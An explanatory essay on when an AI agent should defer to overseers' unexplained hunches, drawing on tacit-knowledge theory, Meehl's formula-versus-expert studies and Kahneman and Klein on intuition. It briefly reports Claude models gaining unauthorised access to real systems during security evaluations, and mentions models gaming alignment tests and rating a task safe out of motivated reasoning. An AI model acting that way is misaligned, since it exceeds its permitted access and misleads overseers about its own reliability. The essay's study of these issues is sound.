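# When AI systems should defer to human judgments that cannot be explained or checked

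## What it means to defer to a judgment nobody can explain

People who oversee AI systems sometimes stop or approve an action because of a judgment they cannot explain and nobody can check in time. An AI system defers when it acts on their judgment in place of its own, either because they are more likely to be right or because they have the authority to decide. When it should defer depends partly on how good unexplained human judgment is and partly on how much reason people have to trust the AI system's judgment.

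Suppose that an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out long tasks by itself) runs a company's servers. It proposes moving the customer records to new machines on Saturday night. The agent has rehearsed the move on a copy of the data, compared the records before and after, and made a backup. It rates the move as safe. An engineer who has looked after these servers for twelve years reads the plan and says, "Don't. Something is off." The agent asks what is wrong. She reads the plan again and still feels that something is off, but she cannot say what.

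She is the agent's overseer, meaning the company recognises her authority to approve, stop or correct the agent's actions. Her objection is the only sign of trouble the agent has. No tests have failed, and nothing in the logs looks odd. Waiting also carries a risk, because the old machines are nearly full.

Feelings like hers are familiar in technical work. Carter, in *Intuition in the Age of AI*, reports that engineers describe sensing that a model's output is off before the metrics show it. Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, claims more generally that experts pick up weak signals and anticipate instability before any formal indicator changes. Neither text measures how often such feelings are right.

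### Knowing more than one can tell

Discussions of such judgments usually start with the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was recognizing a face. Most people can pick out a friend among thousands of strangers but cannot say which features they go by, and any description they give would fit many other people.

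Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explained this by distinguishing what a person attends to from what a person relies on. A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on dozens of small muscular adjustments. A doctor attends to the illness and relies on details of how the patient looks. People can usually describe what they attend to. They know what they merely rely on by using it, and they can't keep using it that way when they focus on it directly. For example, Polanyi suggested that the word "table" loses its meaning when a person says it twenty times while listening to the sound.

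On this account, the engineer attends to the health of the system while relying on details she has never listed, perhaps the order of the steps or a resemblance to a bad night years ago. An agent that asks her to explain her judgment should expect a poor answer and be careful about what it concludes from it. Polanyi noted that a cyclist may ride perfectly well with an entirely wrong idea of how he keeps his balance. If the engineer guesses that the trouble is in the backup script and the agent shows that the script is fine, the agent has refuted her guess, but her objection may still be correct. Asking is still worthwhile, since Polanyi allowed that people can turn part of a tacit judgment into explicit inference by switching their attention to the details.

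It does not follow that she is right. We can say that Polanyi's cyclist knows how to ride because he stays upright, but her hunch about Saturday has not yet proved correct. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* argues that tacit knowledge must be both tacit and knowledge, and that few accounts of it meet both conditions. Its example is a group of scientists who built an early type of gas laser by copying a working design, including its short electrical lead, without knowing that the lead mattered. They got the lead right, but it is doubtful that any of them *knew* anything about it. An engineer can pick up lucky habits in the same way. "Tacit judgment" is therefore a safer term than "tacit knowledge". It means a judgment whose grounds the person cannot fully state, and it leaves open whether the judgment is any good.

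The sociologist Harry Collins, who had studied those laser builders, later sorted tacit knowledge by what keeps people from writing it down. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguished three kinds:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is whatever someone could describe if they took the trouble. The engineer may know that a colleague changed the billing job on Thursday, and not mention it because she assumes that the agent knows.
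- *Somatic* tacit knowledge consists of things that human bodies and brains can do and their owners cannot describe. Science can sometimes describe them instead. Polanyi gave a formula for cycling: to correct a lean of angle α at speed v, steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No person rides by that formula, though a robot with quick enough reactions might.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do. Collins thinks that nobody can make it explicit as far as we can now foresee. A machine can take over much of a master baker's work, in his example, but not the judgment of how imperfect a loaf may be and still pass.

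The kinds usually occur together. Collins adds in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that they all look and feel the same to the person who meets them, which makes them hard for the agent to tell apart. When an engineer says only "don't", her judgment could come from a forgotten fact, a trained eye or a sense of how much downtime customers will tolerate, and she may not know which. Only the forgotten fact will reliably emerge if the agent asks a few good questions, such as whether anyone has changed anything this week.

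Some writers base the case for human oversight on abilities that are hard to write down. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that people can understand and respond to situations in ways that machines cannot, and that these abilities are uncodifiable, since otherwise somebody would probably have coded them into the machine already. But machines can acquire abilities that nobody has codified. They learned to recognise faces from examples, although nobody ever wrote down how to do it. An ability also isn't accurate just because it is hard to codify.

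### What nobody can say and what nobody can check

A judgment is unverifiable for an agent if the agent cannot test it against evidence or outcomes before acting. This does not depend on whether anyone can explain the judgment. The engineer might say that one record in a million looks wrong, without knowing why, and the agent could open the record and find it corrupt. She might also explain clearly why she expects the new disks to fail within two years, but the agent would have no way to test that by Saturday.

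*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides shared preferences about texts into a part that a computer program can check, a part that words can convey, and a remainder that a model can learn only by training on past judgments. For an academic paper, the examples are reproducible experiments, comparison with appropriate baselines, and elegant presentation, respectively. In this scheme, anything a program can check can also be put into words, because a program is itself a kind of text. The engineer's hunch doesn't fit the scheme, because she cannot say what is wrong, yet everyone would know by Monday whether the migration had damaged the records.

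They would know by Monday whether her hunch was right only if the migration went ahead. If the agent obeys her and doesn't run it on Saturday, the hunch stays untested unless another rehearsal happens to reproduce the fault. Other judgments can't be tested by running the migration at all. If she objects because the company would be moving customers' records abroad without telling them, a flawless migration wouldn't answer her objection.

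Withheld reasons are a different case, in which the engineer may know precisely what is wrong but be unable to say so, because it concerns a colleague under investigation or a merger that the company has not announced. Collins classes secrets as relational tacit knowledge, which is tacit "for no deep reason". *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is a real example. It gives the evaluators' main conclusions about how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. A third party whom both sides trusted could still read that evidence, because it exists in writing, but no third party can read the engineer's reasons. METR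 also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. An overseer with a secret can do something similar by saying "I have a reason and I can't tell you", which is much more informative than "something is off".

### Deferring for accuracy and deferring to authority

The agent might stop because the engineer is probably right, or because the decision is hers to make. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) addresses the first reason. The paper is about people deferring to AI systems, but its terms also apply in the other direction. On the definition Lange adopts, the engineer is an epistemic authority for the agent on a subject if the agent correctly believes that she can and will help it reach the truth about that subject, and if she can do so because she is in a substantially better position to know.

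Philosophers disagree about what to do with such an authority's opinion. Preemptionists hold that it should replace your own reasons. They argue that if the authority has a reliably better track record than you, mixing in your own reasons will tend to make you less accurate. Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, in which you add the authority's opinion to your other reasons and give it a lot of weight. An authority may have overlooked something, and someone who has discarded their own reasons cannot notice the mistake.

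Lange would still have people defer by default, except when the matter lies outside the area in which the authority has proved reliable, when there is evidence of bias or recurring error, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they have independent reasons that the authority plausibly did not consider. The agent could ask whether each exception applies in the engineer's case. The last one is a problem because an agent that has read every line of the logs can nearly always point to something she did not consider, so on a strict reading it would almost never defer to her. That exception also does not account for private information, meaning facts or cues that she may have and the agent lacks. On a total evidence view, such information can let her improve the agent's decision even if she is the less accurate of the two overall.

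Authority to decide can depend on a person's role rather than their ability. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that settles which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. It ranks instructions by their source, so a developer does not have to be cleverer than a user to outrank one. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) separates judgments that need a reference, something to measure them against, from judgments that need an authorization. It argues that people can delegate execution and even verification to machines while keeping the authority to set and revise the purposes the machines serve.

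If the agent learned that the engineer's hunches about migrations had been no better than coin tosses, it would lose its reason to defer for accuracy, but the company's reason for giving her the power to stop things might still hold.

### Vetoes, permissions and values

The engineer's "don't" is a veto, which stops an action the agent would have taken, whereas a permission allows one it would have refused. Suppose that after the migration the agent declines to wipe the old machines because it hasn't tested whether it can restore the data from the backup. "Go ahead," she says, "I've got a good feeling about this one." She can't explain this feeling either, and it may be just as reliable as the earlier one. But if she is wrong this time, the company may lose its records, rather than just the weekend it would lose to a mistaken veto.

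A hunch can be enough to justify stopping an AI agent without being nearly enough to justify letting it proceed. Vetoes usually deserve more deference because doing nothing tends to keep options open, but there are exceptions. A veto halfway through moving records could leave them split between two sets of machines, and a veto on an urgent security fix leaves the hole open. The decision should depend on how bad it would be to stop or proceed wrongly, and whether anyone could undo the mistake.

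The engineer's "off" could also express either a judgment of fact, such as that records will go missing, or a judgment of value, such as that the company ought not to treat its customers this way. An agent that assumes she means the first will run another rehearsal, which won't address her objection if she meant the second. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the published rules for how its models should behave, tells the assistant to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions. But if the engineer can't say which kind of judgment she is making, the agent won't know what kind of evidence would bear on her objection.

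### Neither side can check the other

People cannot be sure that the agent reasons well and shares their goals. If they could, the agent could treat the engineer's objection as one more piece of evidence to weigh. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the likelihood that advanced AI systems will work against the people controlling them, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report.

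Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The company attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Either fault would matter in Saturday's migration. An agent whose task is to finish the migration may rate it as safe because that rating lets it finish, and its written reasons would look much the same if it had judged the migration fairly.

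People also cannot assume that they have found every fault. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Outside checks are limited too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of that report.

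Cotra's remedy is for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outsiders can form their own views without trusting anyone's judgment calls. The engineer has no such evidence to publish, and the agent can share its test results but can't prove that it weighed them honestly.

What the agent should do therefore depends on several questions. The first, which has the oldest evidence, is how experts compare with formulas when both have the same information, and whether experts add anything by spotting a "broken-leg cue", a rare and decisive fact that the formula leaves out. The second is whether the engineer's twelve years of work have made her intuition skilled, since experience does this in some settings and not in others. The third is whether she knows something the agent does not, which somebody has to test, because even real skill adds nothing if the agent already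 has all the information she is responding to. The fourth is what has happened when people have overridden an algorithm's recommendations. The answers help to judge how much weight a bare "don't" deserves as evidence.

Authority might also give an agent a reason to stop, even when the agent expects to be right. Much of the argument for corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown from legitimate overseers, depends on whether it does. Judgments of value and taste need separate treatment, because no outcome can show whether they were right. Any policy of deference also has drawbacks. Anybody can type "something is off", including a person who wants the migration stopped for bad reasons, and an agent that always defers to the engineer will preserve her mistakes along with her skill.

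## How experts compare with formulas given the same information

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether psychologists or fixed rules are right more often when they use the same facts. For example, a psychologist might use a patient's file, with test scores, a life history and perhaps interview notes, to predict whether the patient will recover. The psychologist can weigh up the facts in their head, which is clinical prediction, or a clerk can put them through a fixed rule, which is statistical prediction.

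His question is only about how to combine information, whatever its source. A fixed rule can use very subjective impressions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of its 30 items were as interpretive as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character, and its designer, Wittman, chose the weights by judgment. For the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale was right 90% of the time and the psychiatric staff 52%. The engineer's sense that something is off could in principle be an item in a formula too.

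### What the comparisons found

Meehl found about twenty studies that had compared experts' predictions with those of a statistical method. The statistical method did at least as well in every study, once a later critic had corrected a statistical error in one of them. The oldest dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each offender, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, whereas the count gave a prediction for everyone.

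Grove and his colleagues later searched for every study published in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions of health or behaviour for the same people. They kept a study only if both methods were given the same information, or if one was given everything the other had and more. The remaining 136 studies covered topics including medical diagnosis, success in job training and the bankruptcy of firms.

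Grove and Meehl report that formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the difference was too small to count in the other 64. To count, a difference had to be roughly as large as that between being right 50% and 60% of the time. Grove, Zald, Lebow, Snitz and Nelson published the full analysis in 2000 and put the average advantage of formulas at about 10%. The clinicians' training and experience made little or no difference. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians do better, but the 8 studies that favored clinicians had nothing obvious in common.

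Ægisdóttir and colleagues later reached much the same conclusion from a meta-analysis of 67 studies, all of mental health practitioners. In the most strictly selected comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. Neither result necessarily holds outside health and human behaviour. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) makes this point about weather, horse races and share prices, and it applies to servers too.

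### Whether the comparisons were fair

The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never less, so a lack of information does not explain their results. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from two numbers, an aptitude test score and the student's record at high school. The counsellors had both numbers, further test results, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview with the student. They predicted grades about as well as the equation for women and worse for men. In the full analysis of the 136 studies, clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview.

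Another objection is that averages hide outstanding individuals, or that the researchers tested the wrong experts. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes answered with results for individual judges. In one study, 29 clinical psychologists used scores from a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Five did better than a formula that gave every score equal weight, but none did better than one with weights fitted to the real diagnoses. Dawes also pointed out that critics had had 25 years to produce better experts and had not done so.

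Some clinicians say they don't have to choose between the two methods because they use both. Grove and Meehl reply that this is true in research, where people get ideas wherever they can, but that it doesn't settle what to do about a particular person. If the formula predicts that a prisoner will reoffend and the psychiatrist disagrees, the parole board cannot follow both.

The objection that some mistakes do more harm than others is harder to dismiss. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that doctors and diagnostic rules probably differ because they set different thresholds for calling a patient ill. Which is better then depends on how much harm a missed illness does compared with a false alarm. Dawes answered a similar objection by arguing that most social decisions involve choosing the best of a set of options, such as applicants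 for a course, so it is enough to rank them well. But deciding whether to run Saturday's migration requires a limit on acceptable risk, which a ranking doesn't provide. The engineer and a formula could rank a hundred migrations in the same order of risk and still disagree about this one, because she would stop at a 2% chance of losing records and the formula's designers had set the limit at 5%.

### Why formulas do better

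One reason is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who reads the same file on two different days may rate it differently, depending on which files came before it, while a formula gives the same answer both times.

Lewis Goldberg measured how much this matters by fitting a linear formula, meaning a weighted sum of the test scores, to predict each of the 29 psychologists' own ratings. He fitted the formulas without using the patients' diagnoses, then checked their output against those diagnoses. As Dawes reports, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 26 of the 29 cases. Researchers on judgment call this method bootstrapping. The formula can only contain what the psychologist's ratings reveal, so its advantage comes from applying the same policy every time.

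Kaufmann and Wittmann found that models built to imitate people's judgments were more accurate than those people in 42 of 52 tasks. The average gain in correlation with the outcome was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. There was no gain in four weather-forecasting tasks.

People also weight information poorly. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan showed this by testing "improper" linear models, which are weighted sums with weights that have not been optimised. For some models they chose the weights at random and fixed only the direction of each item, so that, for example, a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and outcomes in four of the studies that Dawes summarised. The last column is for weights fitted to outcomes and then tested on new cases.

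| What was predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

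Random weights did better than the judges in every row. They also did about as well as the models of the judges, or better, which suggests that the judges' weights reflected little expertise beyond knowing whether each item should raise or lower the prediction.

Random weights work because the exact weights hardly matter. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally spread out, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Fitted weights can even do worse than equal ones, as in three of the four rows, because they partly reflect chance patterns in the sample used to estimate them. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that good prediction depends on choosing the right variables and adding them up.

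People are good at noticing what matters but worse at combining it into an overall judgment. Dawes cites a study by Einhorn in which expert pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features for each biopsy, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did. An agent might therefore learn more by asking the engineer to rate several aspects of the plan separately than by asking for one verdict. This works only if she can tell the aspects apart, and she may not be able to do that when her judgment is tacit.

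### Where unexplained knowledge would show up

Despite these results, experts may still know something the formula leaves out. An equation from the 1960s separates the part of an expert's judgment that a formula can copy from the part it can't. It builds on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model", in which people see the world through imperfect cues.

Suppose the company has records of several hundred migrations. For each it has a few cues (such as the amount of data and the number of steps), the engineer's rating beforehand of how well it would go, and a score for how well it went. An analyst fits one linear formula to predict the scores from the cues, and another to predict the engineer's ratings from the same cues. Then

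r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

where

- *r* is the engineer's accuracy, the correlation between her ratings and the scores.
- *Re* is how predictable the outcomes are, the correlation between the scores and the first formula's predictions.
- *Rs* is how closely she follows a linear rule, the correlation between her ratings and the second formula's predictions.
- *G* is how well her rule matches the world, the correlation between the two formulas' predictions.
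- *C* is the correlation between two sets of leftovers: the part of the scores that the first formula misses and the part of her ratings that the second formula misses.

The equation holds because each rating and each score is the sum of a part that follows the cues and a leftover part. On a standard scale, the parts that follow the cues have standard deviations of Rs for ratings and Re for scores, and the leftovers have standard deviations of √(1 − Rs²) and √(1 − Re²). Because of how the analyst fits the formulas, neither set of leftovers correlates with the cues. Ratings and scores can therefore agree only to the extent that the parts that follow the cues match, which gives the first term, or the leftovers match, which gives the second.

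If Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.8, G = 0.9 and C = 0.1, the first term is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504 and the second is 0.1 × 0.714 × 0.6, or about 0.043, so the engineer's accuracy is about 0.55. If the company replaces her with the linear model of her, Rs becomes 1 and the second term disappears, which leaves an accuracy of G·Re = 0.63. The model leaves out whatever she knew beyond the cues, but its consistency more than makes up for that loss. With the other numbers unchanged, she does better than her model only if C is above about 0.29, and better than the formula fitted to the outcomes, whose accuracy is 0.7, only if C is above about 0.46.

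Tacit knowledge that the formula lacks would appear in C, but some tacit knowledge is in G instead. The engineer may weight the cues well without being able to say how, and the analyst can recover her weights from her ratings without asking her. This is useful because experts' accounts of their own methods are often incomplete or wrong, as Larrick and Feiler (2015) note in *Expertise in Decision Making*. But if the engineer responds to a smell of burning or a colleague's evasive answer, and the records contain no such cue, her response ends up among the leftovers. C is positive if that response tends to make her ratings more accurate, and about zero if the leftovers are only moods and slips. A positive C does not have to come from tacit knowledge. She could also be using a rule that isn't a weighted sum, such as "worry only if the disks are old *and* nearly full", and she may be able to explain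 it.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens-model statistics from 259 task settings in 78 papers. C had a mean of 0.05 and a median of 0. Both figures probably understate what people know in real work. Karelaia and Hogarth set C to zero for the many experiments that did not report it, which they thought reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data. When the outcome in a laboratory task is a fixed function of the cues plus random noise, there is nothing else to know.

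C averaged 0.03 when the experimenters gave people the cues and 0.13 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth take this to mean that people were using information the researchers had left out of their models. C also averaged 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts. The experts' extra knowledge did not make them more accurate overall, though, because they matched the cues to outcomes less well than novices did, with an average G of 0.68 against 0.83. Models of the experts outperformed the experts by only 0.01, compared with 0.11 for novices. Putting the experts' average values into the equation suggests that they would have needed a C of roughly 0.23 to match their models.

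An expert who is less accurate than a formula can still improve it. If the engineer's rating were added to the fitted formula as one more cue, the square of the new formula's accuracy would be Re² + C²(1 − Re²). With Re = 0.7, a C of 0.1 raises the accuracy only from 0.700 to 0.704, while a C of 0.3 raises it to 0.73. The combination would then do better than either alone, which is called complementarity. For a given formula, the gain depends only on C, which is hard to infer from the engineer's own accuracy. She could be very accurate because she reads the same cues as the formula and reads them well.

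### Broken legs

Meehl himself supplied the standard example of a good reason to override a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Nobody should still rely on the equation, which has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that its data included none.

This exception is valid, and more data would not remove the need for it, because no designer can include every rare fact. But a broken leg is an unusually good cue. Anyone can check whether the leg is broken, and a broken leg keeps nearly everyone away from the cinema, whatever else is true of them. The engineer with the hunch cannot show anyone what she has noticed, and nobody knows how often migrations fail when she notices it.

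People claim such exceptions too often. Dawes suggests that they remember the times when someone did better than a formula predicted, such as a student with modest test scores who went on to earn a doctorate, and that one vivid case can sway them more than data on hundreds of others. A decision can also affect the evidence used to judge it. An admissions officer who admits a student on a hunch sees that student do well, partly because the course was good, but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. The engineer's veto has the same problem, because when she stops a migration, no one finds out whether it would have worked.

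Formulas also make mistakes that look foolish. Dawes knew of a veterans' hospital in Michigan that stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had been found to do better. A person can spot a formula's obvious errors and still make more errors overall, because their own are less obvious.

People who freely override an accurate formula are likely to make its predictions worse. Suppose a formula's yes-or-no predictions are right 80 times in 100, and someone reverses ten of them. If that person chooses no better than chance, about eight of the ten were right, so the changes introduce eight errors and correct two. To break even, half of the changes must fall on the formula's mistakes, which are only a fifth of its predictions. The clinicians in the 136 studies had many chances to find justified exceptions, since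 most of them had information that the formula lacked. Grove and Meehl think that this extra information, together with luck, explains the 8 studies in which clinicians did better, and that it probably helped clinicians match the formula in some of the others.

An agent can draw only limited conclusions about its overseer from the clinicians' record, because the overseer's position is different. Grove and his colleagues excluded any study in which each side had facts the other lacked, since it would not have fairly tested how well each combined them. But an AI agent and its overseer usually do each have facts the other lacks. For example, the agent may have read every line of the logs, while the engineer overseeing it was there the night something went wrong years ago. Bishop and Trout's *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* turns the finding into a "Golden Rule" in favour of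 formulas, but limits the rule to predictions made from the same evidence.

Grove and his colleagues also left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict while the formula had to answer every time, because the clinicians could have skipped the hard cases. But an overseer with a veto declines to predict in nearly every case. The engineer may let fifty plans pass without comment and object to one. If she had to rate all fifty-one in a study, the result would average her strongest hunch with fifty opinions she would never have volunteered.

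In this comparison, the agent may be closer to the clinician than to the formula. Grove and Meehl counted a method as mechanical only if its predictions were exactly reproducible, and the methods in their studies were tested against real outcomes in the same way as the clinicians. An agent that reasons through an unfamiliar plan, and might reach a different verdict on a second run, is more like the psychologist reading a file than Burgess's count of 21 facts. Its rating of Saturday's migration as safe is a clinical prediction, unless somebody has compared many such ratings with what happened afterwards.

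## When intuition is a skill

The clinicians in those studies were mostly trying to predict things that nobody predicts well, such as how long a patient would stay in a psychiatric hospital or whether an employee would leave a job. In some occupations, people seem to do much better with judgments they can't explain. Fire commanders notice that a house is about to collapse, and neonatal nurses can spot dangerous infections in babies before blood tests turn positive. How much weight an agent should give the engineer's hunch depends partly on whether her work is more like theirs or a clinical psychologist's.

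### Deciding by recognition

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how the commanders of firefighting companies decide what to do at a fire. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by Kahneman and Klein, reports that the commanders usually thought of only one option, which was all they needed. The researchers had expected them to compare two, because there was no time to list every option.

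Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model, which has four steps:

1. The commander recognises the fire as a kind he knows. He has built up a store of such patterns over more than ten years, from fires he has fought and fires he has imagined or talked about.
2. The pattern brings a plausible plan to mind, and he considers it before any other.
3. He imagines carrying out the plan in this building to see whether it would work.
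4. If it would work, he acts on it. If it has a flaw he adjusts it, and if he can't easily fix the flaw he turns to the next most plausible plan and imagines that one.

The plan comes to mind automatically, whereas imagining how it would go takes deliberate effort. The engineer's hunch could have come from either process. She may have pictured the migration running and sensed that something would go wrong, or the plan may not have matched any migration she knows. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise an abnormal situation as a sign of real expertise, and a person can do this without knowing what is wrong.

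The model builds on research into chess. William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated that masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight, which lets them find a good move without calculating every possibility. Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". If he is right, a skilled hunch always depends on cues that somebody could in principle identify, even if the person with the hunch cannot.

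Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in newborn intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing an infection but at first could not say how. The researchers asked them about particular cases in detail and compiled a list of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the cues, which then went into a training programme. An agent could use the same method by asking the engineer which past migration this one reminds her of and what she noticed that night, instead of asking why she objects.

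The fireground studies are better evidence of how commanders decide than of how well they decide. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking practitioners about their colleagues, and they treat the best practitioners as the standard. Meehl's successors compare experts with the best available formula, which is a harder test. A commander could outperform all his colleagues and still do worse than a formula.

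### What intuition needs in order to become skill

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he still felt sure of them. He called this feeling the illusion of validity. He and Klein, who had started from opposite views of intuition, spent several years working out where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed.

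On their account, intuition becomes a skill under two conditions. First, the environment must be high-validity, meaning that cues people could identify have stable relationships with what happens later. Second, people must have an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Both conditions follow from the idea that intuition is recognition, since a person can recognise only patterns that exist and that they have had a chance to learn.

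A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, so a commander has something to learn. Share prices are different, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price. High validity doesn't require certainty, since good poker players reliably find better bets without ever knowing the next card.

Kahneman and Klein use these conditions to reinterpret comparisons between experts and formulas. They think the results show that people do worse than formulas in *low-validity* environments, where cues are weak. Statistical analysis can detect weak cues, and a formula then applies them consistently. When cues are simple and strong, people usually find them. Formulas also do better on highly predictable tasks, where people err mainly because their attention wanders.

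James Shanteau had reached a similar view in 1992, when he reviewed evidence on which professions develop real expertise. He found it in livestock judges, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Besides predictability and feedback, Shanteau thought it helped to judge things that stay the same, such as soil samples, rather than things that change, such as patients.

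Robin Hogarth added that feedback can mislead, and he called environments where experience teaches people the wrong lesson "wicked". His best example is a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. An overseer can be misled in the same way. If the engineer gets worried and halts a migration halfway, the halt may leave the records in a mess, and she will remember the mess as proof that she was right to worry. Vetoing the migration before it starts does less harm, but then she doesn't find out whether her worry was justified.

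### Skill at one task and confidence in another

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. Auditors can be skilled with hard figures, such as the money customers owe, but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. The engineer may likewise be excellent at telling when a server is unhealthy, a problem she sees every day, but no better than her colleagues at judging a migration plan if she has seen only twenty. An agent that keeps a single trust score for her will therefore trust her too much on some questions and too little on others.

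We can't tell from her confidence which questions those are. Kahneman and Klein argue that correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same from the inside. They give the example of a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and you have to say how much the ball costs. "10 cents" comes to mind at once, but a few seconds of arithmetic would show that the answer is 5 cents. About half of the students at some top American universities got it wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective ones.

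People tend to feel confident when their information forms a consistent story, even if the information is poor. Three reports that all repeat the same rumour can make someone surer than one good measurement would. "I'm absolutely certain something is off" is therefore not much better evidence than "something is off".

Klein noticed that some experts know their limits. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists tend to refuse to make judgments outside their field, perhaps because they soon face the consequences of their mistakes. An overseer who regularly says "I can't tell" about some kinds of plan gives an agent more reason to listen when she does object.

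### Problems with the two conditions

It is often hard to know in advance whether an environment has high validity. Kahneman and Klein admit that when Philip Tetlock began his long study of political forecasting, nobody could be sure how it would turn out. Only the results showed that experts' long-range forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein inferred that long-range political events are unpredictable. But if we judge an environment valid because its experts do well, we can't then use its validity to explain or predict how well they do.

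An independent check is whether a formula can predict the outcomes, which Re measures in the lens model equation. A high Re shows that there is something to learn, but a low Re is weaker evidence that there isn't, because the formula may lack the right cues. A formula built from the medical literature before anyone interviewed the newborns' nurses would have missed some of the cues they were using.

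Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee skill. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn but were swayed by how a player looked and neglected statistics that mattered. Skill also depends on talent, motivation and the type of practice. And a skilled person may face a case their skill doesn't cover, as a firefighter might in a skyscraper whose structure has lost its heat shielding. So an agent can't decide whether to trust a particular judgment just from the person's environment and history of learning.

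Most work falls somewhere between firefighting and picking shares, and Klein and Kahneman still disagree about intuition there. In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that big business decisions such as mergers don't take place in high-validity environments but have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman said he would be wary of experts' intuition unless they had dealt with the same kind of problem many times, but neither said how much structure or experience is enough.

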